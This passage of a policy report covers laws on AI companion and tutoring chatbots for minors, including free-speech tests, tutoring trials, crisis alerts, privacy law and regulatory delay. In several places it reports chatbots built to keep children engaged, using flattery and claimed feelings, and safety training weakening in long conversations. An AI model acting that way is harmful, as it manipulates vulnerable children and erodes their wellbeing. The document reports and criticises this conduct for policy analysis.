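The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chose the sentence a child reads. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's decisions would still be expressive if its owners left them to an AI system. The court also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A companion chatbot that learns to keep a child talking is more like such a feed than like a newspaper.

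Neither argument seems likely to win completely. A state could ban political topics from chatbots if no output counted as speech, and even a rule against falsely claiming to be a therapist might be in doubt if every output were fully protected. Courts will more likely protect the ideas in a conversation while giving states more room to regulate memory, notifications and deception.

### Three chatbot rules under the tests

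A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI probably faces the lighter test for factual disclosures and should pass. The notice is true and short, and hardly anyone disputes it. Repeating it every hour is a greater burden, especially in a story where the user knows the character is fictional, but a court would probably still accept it. California's requirement to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is more likely to fail, because it is more like Colorado's health message.

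**A ban on simulated romance with minors** probably faces strict scrutiny, because whether it applies depends on what is said in the conversation. States have a good defense when the conversation is sexually explicit, because the Supreme Court held in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) that they may keep from minors some sexual material that adults may buy. But a chatbot character can tell a 16-year-old that he loves her without saying anything sexual, and she can read the same words in a novel from the school library.

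A state restricting simulated romance with minors would argue that it is regulating how a product treats a child, not what the child may read. It would still need evidence that simulated romance harms minors. The best trial linking a friendly chatbot to attachment studied adults, which would probably not be enough under *Brown*, although it might be under Clay's approach. A narrower rule against personas that claim to have real feelings would be easier to defend, because governments can generally prohibit businesses from deceiving customers.

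If a law requires chatbots to check every user's age, the level of scrutiny probably depends on what adults lose by refusing. If they lose only sexual role-play, *Paxton* points to intermediate scrutiny, and the rule should survive. If they lose the whole chatbot, they also lose access to ordinary information, and a man who wants to ask about depression without identifying himself may decide not to ask. That rule would face at least intermediate scrutiny, and strict scrutiny if the law selects chatbots by what they talk about. New York's approach is easier to defend because adults who decline the check can still use a restricted version.

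Exemptions could also subject a law to strict scrutiny. Clay applied it to Ohio's law partly because of an exemption based on subject matter. A company could make the same argument against SB 243's exemption for characters that can only discuss their video game, or New York's exemption for some chatbots that can't respond on other topics.

### Challenges to chatbot laws and federal override

No one appears to have challenged a state's companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026. In the nearest case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July over its ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*). A judge refused to block the ban, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling offers little guidance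 on ordinary conversation, because the images harm identifiable people who never agreed to them.

Challenges may still come. NetChoice sued Ohio ten days before the state's law took effect, and xAI sued Minnesota only days before its law did. New York's chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of Adam's Law on 1 July, and both require far more of companies than a notice. The Sixth Circuit held that NetChoice couldn't represent the rights of children who use its members' sites, so a challenge based on users' right to receive speech may need a teenage plaintiff.

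Congress could also override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would not override state laws protecting children. Companion chatbot laws for minors are therefore probably safer from federal override than most other state AI laws. The exception might not fully cover a law that also restricts adults,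 such as New York's, which restricts them until they pass an age check.

British and Australian lawmakers have more freedom than American ones. Britain's Human Rights Act protects expression but allows proportionate restrictions, and a court can't strike down an Act of Parliament even if it finds a violation. Australia's constitution protects only political communication, so challengers to the country's under-16 law have to argue that teenagers' accounts matter to politics. A ban on simulated romance with children would be much harder to challenge on that ground.

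## Whether tutoring chatbots need different rules

The main reason to treat tutoring chatbots differently from companion chatbots is that their aims differ. A good tutor gradually makes herself unnecessary, so a pupil who has learned to solve quadratic equations no longer needs her help with them. A companion app loses a customer when its user stops needing it. Lawmakers, however, wrote most of the new chatbot laws with companions in mind.

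In practice the contrast is less clear. Duolingo, a language-learning app whose paid version includes conversations with an AI character, uses streaks and reminders to bring learners back every day. Daily practice helps people remember vocabulary, so a streak may help a learner. But the company earns the same subscription fee whether she is improving or just maintaining her streak. Companies that sell to schools also have an incentive to encourage frequent use, because a school is unlikely to renew a licence that pupils hardly use.

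General assistants make it even harder to separate tutoring chatbots from companion chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, and Google added a similar feature to Gemini. Students can switch the mode off when they only want the answer. Time spent using a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of whether it works as a tutor, and a better one is what students can do without it.

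### What happened in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how generative AI affected learning at a large high school in Turkey. The trial, described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, from the ninth to the eleventh grade. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised maths problems and then took a test without any help. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with textbooks and notes only, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints.

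| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% more | No detectable difference |

At these percentages, if students without AI solved 30 of 100 practice problems and averaged 60 on the test, students with the plain chatbot would solve about 44 problems and average about 50 on the test. Students with the hint-giving version would solve about 68 problems and still average 60 on the test.

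The hint-giving version therefore avoided the harm but didn't teach students more than their textbooks did. A company could truthfully advertise the 127% figure, and many parents would take it as a measure of learning. Students who had used the plain chatbot also misjudged their progress and did not think they had learned less.

### What the hints changed

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", and many simply asked it for the answer. Suppose a pupil has to factorise x² + 5x + 6. A plain chatbot writes (x + 2)(x + 3), and he copies it. A chatbot that gives hints asks him for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add to 5. If he suggests 1 and 6, it asks him to check their sum, so he has to do the step that the test will require.

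But the researchers also gave the hint version the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' advice on common mistakes. Plain GPT-4 got only about half of the problems right, so some students who relied on it were studying wrong methods. The trial can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of being accurate. For similar reasons, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that better design can reduce the harm. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but this may make copying more tempting, because the copied answer is nearly always right.

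Hints can also fail: a pupil who has been stuck for fifteen minutes may get nothing from a fourth hint and open another chatbot that will give him the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether tutors with such safeguards adapt their help when a student stays stuck. The evidence therefore does not support a rule banning tutors from ever giving answers.

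### Trials in which pupils learned more

Some trials have found learning gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a Google model trained for teaching, used in a maths platform's chat sessions, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked the model's draft replies before pupils saw them. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone.

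That is an impressive result against a demanding comparison, and unlike the practice scores in Turkey, it measures whether pupils could apply what they had learned to something new. But the trial was small, and the companies that ran it have a commercial interest in the product. An adult also read every message during the trial, and pupils using a chatbot at home in the evening don't have that supervision.

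Adults were also closely involved in a World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025. Secondary school students used Microsoft's chatbot in teacher-led after-school sessions for six weeks, and their English improved by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't offered the sessions. Some of that gain may have come from the extra teaching time. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* notes that students in a university physics course learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. But university students are older and chose to be there.

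The 2026 research on minors is still limited. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes one large trial of teachers' own use of AI, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial, thinks some of the teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. If he is right, AI can harm pupils' learning even when the pupils never use a chatbot, and rules for tutoring chatbots would not affect that.

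*SafeTutors* (2026) tested how well ten freely downloadable models teach maths, physics and chemistry. Teaching failures, such as giving too much away or reinforcing a misconception, rose from 17.7% to 77.8% as conversations went on, and larger models were not reliably better. The test involved no pupils, so it judged the models' replies rather than what anyone learned. All ten were general models, and none was a finished tutoring product. Still, the pattern resembles a problem OpenAI has acknowledged, that safety training can weaken in long conversations.

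### Age limits, defaults and lawsuits

A minimum age makes little sense for a product meant for children. Barring under-16s from a maths tutor would exclude most of the people it was built to teach, and some would turn to a general assistant that just gives them answers. Age checks are also much easier in schools, which already know their pupils' ages and can create their accounts without face scans.

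Safe defaults suit tutoring chatbots. A chatbot could start by giving hints rather than answers, with only a teacher able to change the setting. It could remember that a pupil confuses area with perimeter but not that her parents are separating. It doesn't need a persona that says it misses her, or notifications at midnight. A duty of care could also cover learning, by requiring companies to test whether pupils do worse once they no longer have the chatbot.

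Time limits for tutoring chatbots need more thought. The text of Adam's Law published by GovBuddy sets a default limit of two hours a day and gives schools no power to change it. Two hours is plenty on most evenings but could be too short the weekend before an exam, especially for a pupil whose parents never linked an account.

Lawsuits are a weak way to make tutoring chatbots teach better. American courts have generally refused to let students sue schools for poor teaching, partly because it is hard to prove why a particular child failed to learn. A family whose son relied on a chatbot and did badly in algebra would face much the same problem. A school that pays for the chatbot can more easily seek a remedy by enforcing its contract or by ceasing to pay.

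### What schools can demand as buyers

Social media companies never had to satisfy schools. Children signed up for free, and no school bought Instagram for its pupils. When a school district buys a tutor, it can publish its requirements, invite bids, test the products and write conditions into the contract. Those conditions could include:

- hint mode by default, and a warning before the company changes the underlying model;
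- results from tests that pupils take without the chatbot, rather than figures on logins or practice scores;
- safety and teaching tests that use long conversations;
- an agreed route for crisis alerts, including at night and during holidays.

A state or country has much more bargaining power than a single school. In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for AI products in schools, on matters such as filtering and monitoring. New South Wales went further and built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, which is meant to stick to schoolwork and guide pupils rather than write their essays.

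Schools can also choose badly. In 2024 Los Angeles' school district launched a chatbot called Ed under a contract worth up to $6 million. Within months the start-up behind it collapsed, and the district switched the chatbot off. A school's choice binds families who might have refused the product. California's new package of child safety laws partly addresses this by letting families opt out of school laptops, according to Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

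The larger weakness is that schools control only what they buy. A school contract has no effect on a pupil's own ChatGPT account.

### Student-privacy law and the new COPPA rule

In the United States, privacy law gives schools more control over pupils' conversations with tutoring chatbots. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a school shares a pupil's records. A school can share them without consent with a company doing work its own staff would otherwise do, but the school must keep direct control over how the company uses them. If the conversations count as education records, parents can ask to read them.

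FERPA is hard to enforce. Its main penalty is the loss of federal funding, which the Department of Education has never imposed, and families can't sue under it. Many states have therefore passed laws that apply directly to companies. A 2014 California law bars companies that run school services from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising.

COPPA adds protection for pupils under 13. FTC guidance allows a school to consent on parents' behalf, but only if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes. The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under the amended rule, companies can't keep children's data indefinitely, must have a written security programme, and need separate parental consent to disclose data to a third party unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

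This last change affects many tutoring start-ups because they rely on a model run by a larger company. Sending an 11-year-old's question to that company to get a reply is integral to tutoring, but the FTC does not consider it integral to let the company train its next model on the question, so that use needs separate consent.

The protection has gaps. The FTC considered adding school consent to the amended rule but left it out, so the practice still depends on guidance that a later commission could change. COPPA generally doesn't apply to nonprofits such as Khan Academy, or to pupils aged 13 and over. For most secondary school pupils, state law and the school's contract matter more.

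### When a pupil tells a maths tutor she is in distress

Suppose a 14-year-old is working through simultaneous equations with her school's tutoring chatbot at night. After her third wrong answer, she types that she can't do anything right and that everyone would be better off if she weren't here.

If a student writes something during a maths lesson that suggests she may be suicidal, the tutoring chatbot should stop the lesson, respond kindly and ask her plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. Research suggests that asking directly doesn't put the idea into someone's head. The chatbot should also offer a button that connects her to a crisis line, rather than post a phone number and return to the equations. It should tell her that it is software and that a trained adult will see what she wrote, so that she doesn't find this out later and feel betrayed. It shouldn't promise secrecy or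 act as her counsellor.

The alert should go to someone trained to deal with it, which in England means the school's designated safeguarding lead and in the United States usually means a counsellor. An email to her maths teacher might sit unread until morning, so the school needs staff on call or a crisis service that can respond at night. Whoever responds should normally contact her parents the same evening unless there are signs that someone at home is hurting her, a judgement software shouldn't make alone.

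Most upsetting messages are less serious, and a tutor that reported all of them would teach pupils to hide their feelings. A school might agree on something like this:

| What the pupil writes | What the tutor does | Who should know |
|---|---|---|
| She is stupid and hates fractions | Offers an easier step and some encouragement | Nobody |
| Classmates mock her and she dreads school | Listens briefly and suggests an adult she could talk to | A counsellor, on the next school day |
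| Everyone would be better off without her | Stops the lesson, asks about suicide and offers a crisis line | On-call staff at once, then usually her parents |
| An adult at home hits her | Takes it seriously and explains that it can't keep this secret | Trained staff, who contact child protection services before deciding what to tell her parents |

Schools also need enough staff to read the alerts. In a district where 20,000 pupils each sent 50 messages a week, a million in total, software that wrongly flagged one message in 2,000 would produce 500 false alarms a week. If the district had one counsellor for every 375 pupils, roughly the American average, each counsellor would have to check nine or ten false alarms a week as well as the real ones. That workload is manageable only if the district plans for it.

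Students do make these disclosures on school devices. Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions* describes Securly's analysis of more than 1.2 million student conversations with AI on school-issued devices in 1,300 American districts. The analysis found growing educational use but also serious safety concerns. Securly sells student safety software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

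State chatbot laws differ in how they would treat the Thursday conversation. New York's restrictions would let the tutor respond to what the girl had just written, but the limit on using what she said in earlier sessions has no exception for safety. If she hinted at the same thing on Friday, the tutor might not be allowed to connect the two remarks. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its limits on memory exempt information needed to keep a child safe.

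The crisis rules in Adam's Law mention parents and crisis lines but not school staff. Once a chatbot company alerts a parent, it must keep the relevant conversation for at least three years, even if its contract with the school requires it to delete pupils' data every summer.

### Which tutors the laws exempt

New York's law has no exemption for education. The closest exemption, in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers chatbots offered solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". A company could argue that helping with algebra is technical assistance, but it would then have to show that its chatbot is "unable to respond" on any other topic.

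Few tutors built on a language model could meet that test. Such a model can discuss almost anything, and a company restricts it by instructing it to stick to maths or by screening messages with other software. Both methods sometimes fail. If one off-topic question in 200 gets through, the tutor can still discuss other subjects, even though it rarely does.

| Product | Would New York's exemption cover it? |
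|---|---|
| Older maths software that picks from prewritten hints | It has no need of one, because the law covers only generative AI |
| A maths-only tutor built on a language model | Possibly, if a court accepts that strong filters make it "unable" to leave the subject |
| Khanmigo, which covers many subjects and has offered role-play with historical and literary figures | Probably not |
| ChatGPT or Gemini in a study mode | No, because the student can leave the mode |

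The condition could also discourage companies from letting a maths tutor respond properly to a suicidal pupil, because that response would be on a topic other than maths and could put the exemption at risk. A company might protect its exemption by having separate software display a fixed crisis message, but the girl needed a better response than that on Thursday night. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and could clarify that crisis help doesn't count as going off topic.

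Tutors without an exemption can still operate, but they must avoid all twelve prohibited features. Some of these bans, such as the one on encouraging secrecy, would do a tutor no harm, but others affect ordinary teaching. A tutor may not imply that it has a "professional relationship" or "an authority figure role" with a pupil, so even calling itself the pupil's tutor is risky. The ban on flattery doesn't define the term, so it could discourage a tutor from praising good work. If a pupil mentions that she has dyslexia, the tutor probably can't use that information the next day to present problems differently.

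Georgia's law, which takes effect in July 2027, restricts tutoring chatbots much less. Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* exempts a "narrowly tailored educational tool" designed solely to support specific curriculum objectives and not to provide open-ended companionship. The exemption depends on what the company designed the product to do, so an occasional off-topic reply wouldn't end it. Many tutoring chatbots wouldn't need the exemption, because a chatbot counts as a companion under Georgia's definition only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a conversation about personal matters.

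But a tutoring chatbot outside Georgia's definition is also exempt from the law's crisis rules, even though a student might tell it the same things she would tell a companion chatbot.

California exempts universities, but not schools, from Adam's Law if they offer a chatbot only for educational use. That is a strange choice, since the law protects children and most university students are adults. The state's definition of a companion chatbot probably excludes a narrow maths tutor but might include a friendly all-subject one. Adam's Law lets a chatbot remember educational settings and bans praise only when it is excessive or "disproportionate to the context", so a tutor could still congratulate a pupil for solving a hard problem.

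### Whether to exempt tutors

The Business Council of New York State and Ambrose both worry that broad chatbot rules would take useful tools away from children, and the case for exempting tutoring chatbots starts from this worry. Memory and encouragement also serve a different purpose in a tutor than in a companion, since a tutor that forgets a pupil's mistakes has to start again each time. A small tutoring company might leave a state rather than risk heavy penalties, and its pupils could turn to a general assistant that gives them the answers.

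The main argument against exempting tutoring chatbots is that children use the same apps for schoolwork and for talking about their feelings. Common Sense Media, which supported New York's bill, argues in *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026) that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted source. This is plausible, since a child who gets correct chemistry answers from a chatbot may also trust what it says about friendships. Adam Raine also began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. An exemption based on a product's label would be easy to exploit too, because a company could add a few worksheets to a companion chatbot and sell it as a tutor.

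Companies can also accept rules that contain no broad exemption for education. OpenAI supported Adam's Law and said it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than a start-up, though California delays its audit requirement until 2032 for companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

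There is a stronger case for exempting tutoring chatbots from particular restrictions than from the whole law. Under a partial exemption, a tutor could remember a pupil's mistakes and learning needs, call itself a tutor and praise good work. It would still have to respond when a pupil is in crisis, refuse sexual conversations, disclose that it is software and never encourage a child to keep secrets from adults. A study-buddy chatbot that told a lonely pupil it had missed her would break the same rules as a companion chatbot that did so.

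## Why rules kept arriving after the harm

American states passed their first chatbot laws for children after teenagers had died, and most social media rules came even longer after the harm began. Researchers and campaigners blame the delays on slow science, secretive companies and lobbying, among other causes. The history of social media shows how much each contributed.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

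Amy Orben, the Cambridge psychologist who co-wrote the study of 355,358 adolescents, thinks societies keep repeating the same mistake. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes four stages:

1. Children take up a new technology quickly and adults become alarmed.
2. Politicians, who gain from looking tough on it, ask scientists for answers.
3. Researchers start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. They begin with very broad questions, such as whether it harms children in general.
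4. The results come slowly and conflict. Then a newer technology attracts everyone's attention, and the process restarts.

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictive laws. Researchers later criticised his methods, and adolescent aggression remained a problem. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler look for a psychological reason why the worry shifts from one technology to the next, focusing on adults' own experience of each one. They take no position on whether any of the technologies is harmful.

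Orben's account fits the research on social media well, since much of it focused on total screen time and found small, disputed average effects. It fits recent politics less well. She expects a new technology to reduce pressure on the old one, but social media companies have faced more pressure since chatbots spread, including Australia's age limit and the American verdicts. Past false alarms also don't show that the alarm about chatbots is false, because a chatbot can reply to a child who mentions suicide and a radio drama couldn't.

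### The Collingridge dilemma

Even good research may come too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have adjusted to it, and changing the technology is slow and expensive.

Orben's example is Britain's attempt to make pornography sites check ages. Parliament passed a law in 2017, when millions of adults already used these sites anonymously, so any check meant collecting very sensitive information about them. Ministers abandoned the plan in October 2019, and the sites didn't have to run effective checks until July 2025, under a different law.

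Bernstein concludes that governments should restrict companion chatbots now, before children and companies depend on them. Orben is wary of precaution as a general policy, because it can block useful technology and tends to ignore benefits. But she agrees that waiting for full proof means waiting too long. Like Collingridge, she would choose options that are easy to correct. By that test, switching off a chatbot's memory for minors is a fairly safe early step, because a company can reverse it with an update, while requiring every adult to upload a passport would be much harder to undo.

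### What held up action on social media

Companies' secrecy explains part of the delay. Facebook's researchers posted the finding about teenage girls' body image on an internal message board in March 2020, and the public learned of it 18 months later. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, testified that the company had also surveyed how often users encountered bullying, self-harm and violence. According to OPB, he said Meta published estimates of rule violations instead, which gave "a false impression of safety". But secrecy can't explain why Congress has still not acted five years after Frances Haugen's disclosures.

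Lawmakers' wish for causal proof seems to explain less of the delay than the public debate suggests. In February 2019 Britain's chief medical officers said the research was too inconclusive for them to recommend limits on screen time, but the government proposed a duty of care two months later.

The demand for proof may still help companies. Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University described a self-reinforcing cycle in *Science* in 2025. In the University of Cambridge's summary, companies leave safety research to outside scientists who lack the money and data to produce strong evidence in time. Governments then struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for the research.

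Laws tied to particular services cause a different kind of delay, because each new product needs a new law. Britain's Online Safety Act passed nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch but covered only some chatbots, and ministers didn't promise to close the gap until February 2026. Senator Ed Markey, who wrote COPPA, similarly complained in a 2026 speech in the Congressional Record that companies' business model had "evolved far faster than our laws".

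Regulators with broader laws have moved sooner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to minors. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI 20 months later.

Scandals and deaths best explain when governments started to act. Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about her death in January 2019, and the British proposal followed in April. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act about five months after Haugen's disclosures, and a California senator introduced SB 243 three months after Garcia's suit. Scandal and secrecy are connected, though, because the public often learns through a scandal what a company already knew.

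### Lobbying and the Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the usual example of a popular bill defeated by lobbying. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to design their products in ways that limit listed harms to minors, such as certain mental health disorders and sexual abuse. It would also let children and parents switch off features such as endless scrolling, according to CT Mirror (2026).

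The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never allowed a vote. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) describes how Amazon, Google and Meta used their connections. The three companies' political action committees had given $198,000 since 2011 to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and his fundraising groups. One of his former senior aides was lobbying against the bill for Google and NetChoice. Lobbyists also told Republicans that the bill would silence opponents of abortion, and told Democrats that it would remove material supporting LGBTQ people.

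A Republican aide quoted in Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024) said the bill would have passed if leaders had allowed a vote. If so, the companies needed to persuade only a few leaders. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reports that Meta spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying that year, the most of any technology company. That total covers every subject it lobbied on.

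But many opponents had their own reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union, some LGBTQ groups and conservative House members feared censorship. Senator Rand Paul called the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). Some technology companies, including Microsoft and Snap, supported it. Lobbying probably worked as well as it did because it amplified objections that lawmakers already took seriously.

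The bill had to start again in 2025. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, with a version of KOSA that leaves out the duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The Record's *House passes kids online safety bill* reports that the package would also make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. Blumenthal and Blackburn called it "dead on arrival". A Senate committee approved their version again on 5 August, when it had 75 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

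Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of each chamber treat the duty of care as a red line.

The annual defence bill may be the best chance for any child safety measure to pass this year. Senators have proposed an amendment to it that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, but this measure is separate from KOSA (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). There was no sign by early December that KOSA had passed, and if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it yet again.

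### Delay in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia were slow to act even though they have no First Amendment and a company there can't usually stop a popular government bill by winning over a few legislative leaders. Instagram launched in 2010, and neither country had a general law on children's safety on social media until more than a decade later.

In Australia, almost all the delay came before the government decided to act. Parliament passed the under-16 law about a week after ministers introduced it in November 2024, and the law took effect a year later. In Britain, the government proposed its duty nine years after Instagram's launch but took more than six years to bring it into force. Four prime ministers held office between the proposal and the Act, and ministers rewrote the bill after a long dispute over adults' speech. Ofcom then needed time to write codes of practice.

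Late political attention is therefore the best single explanation outside the United States. Secrecy also contributed, because British and Australian ministers couldn't see the companies' research either. In Britain, much of the remaining delay came from writing and applying a complicated law. Courts can also delay rules, as injunctions have in the United States. In August 2026, a French law barring under-15s from social media was blocked on constitutional grounds, OPB reports.

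### How long each technology went without rules

The table below uses the first well-known product of each kind and the first binding rule for children that had it in mind.

| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | Myspace, August 2003 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| First widely reported harm | A 14-year-old's suit against Myspace over a sexual assault, June 2006 | Garcia's suit against Character.AI, October 2024 |
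| First binding rule for children | California's law letting minors delete their posts, September 2013 | California's SB 243, October 2025 |
| Date in force | January 2015 | January 2026 |
| Launch to rule in force | About 11 years | About 3 years |
| Reported harm to rule in force | About 8½ years | About 14 months |

These dates are debatable. California's deletion law was very narrow. The first broad rules for social media came after 18 years, when the UK children's code applied in full, and the first for chatbots will come after just over four, when New York's law takes effect. But the wait for SB 243 was about eight years if counted from Replika's launch in 2017.

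Chatbots went without rules for about eight fewer years than social media did. Only about one year of that difference came from an earlier scandal. Most of it came from lawmakers responding faster, partly because they had learned from social media. MLex's *US regulators to use same playbook for battling social-media harms for chatbots* describes officials reusing an earlier strategy, and bereaved parents' groups already knew how to lobby.

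The chatbot scandals were also harder to dismiss. A federal court threw out the Myspace suit in 2007 under Section 230, but most of Garcia's claims survived. The complaints also quoted what the chatbots had written.

Lawmakers have mostly learned to react faster, but the first chatbot rules still came after children had died. A bill on AI toys may be a sign that lawmakers are starting to act earlier, since apparently no comparable death prompted it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists the bill among the measures approved alongside KOSA. Lawmakers have been slower to learn which rules work. Several states copied break reminders from social media even though the best available test had found almost no effect.

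### Ways to act earlier

Britain requires services covered by the Online Safety Act to assess the risks to children before making a significant design change. California will require something similar of chatbot companies from July 2027. The weakness is that companies do much of this testing themselves.

Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm, like those for vehicle crashes and polluted waterways. Australia has had a partial version since 2015, when it created a commissioner who takes complaints about cyberbullying of children. A registry might have revealed the early Character.AI cases sooner. Juliana Peralta died in November 2023 and Sewell Setzer in February 2024, but the public didn't learn of the lawsuit over Setzer's death until October 2024, or the one over Peralta's until September 2025. If both families had known where to report, an investigator could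 have seen that one app was linked to two deaths less than four months apart. Reports alone can't show what caused a death or how common such cases are.

**Access to company data.** Since October 2025, researchers approved under the European Union's Digital Services Act have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines. This applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes most companion apps. Orben and Matias propose that governments require less evidence before trying out remedies if a company obstructs research or hides its own tests, which would give companies another reason to cooperate.

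A legislature could pass an early rule that expires after, say, three years unless the evidence supports renewing it. Examples for chatbots are hard to find. The nearest is probably Australia's under-16 law, which requires an independent review within two years but stays in force whatever the review finds.

Critics reply that acting early means copying rules nobody has tested. Joe Mullin of the EFF, in a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick, Mullin and Gellis, objects that the House tried to pass many bills at once under an "ultra-expedited process", with different age checks for different services. Countries have also been quick to copy one another. OPB lists Britain, Canada, Denmark, Indonesia and New Zealand among those planning to follow Australia's age limit, although most Australian children under 16 still use social media.

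Orben and Matias propose testing remedies while research on the harm continues. Britain did a modest version of this when it tested curfews and time limits with 309 families before announcing default protections for older teenagers. Giving a law an expiry date would add some pressure to measure its results, but it would also give companies a fixed date to lobby towards. Legislatures can also renew laws out of habit. The US Congress, for example, has repeatedly extended Section 702, a surveillance power it first passed in 2008 with an expiry date.
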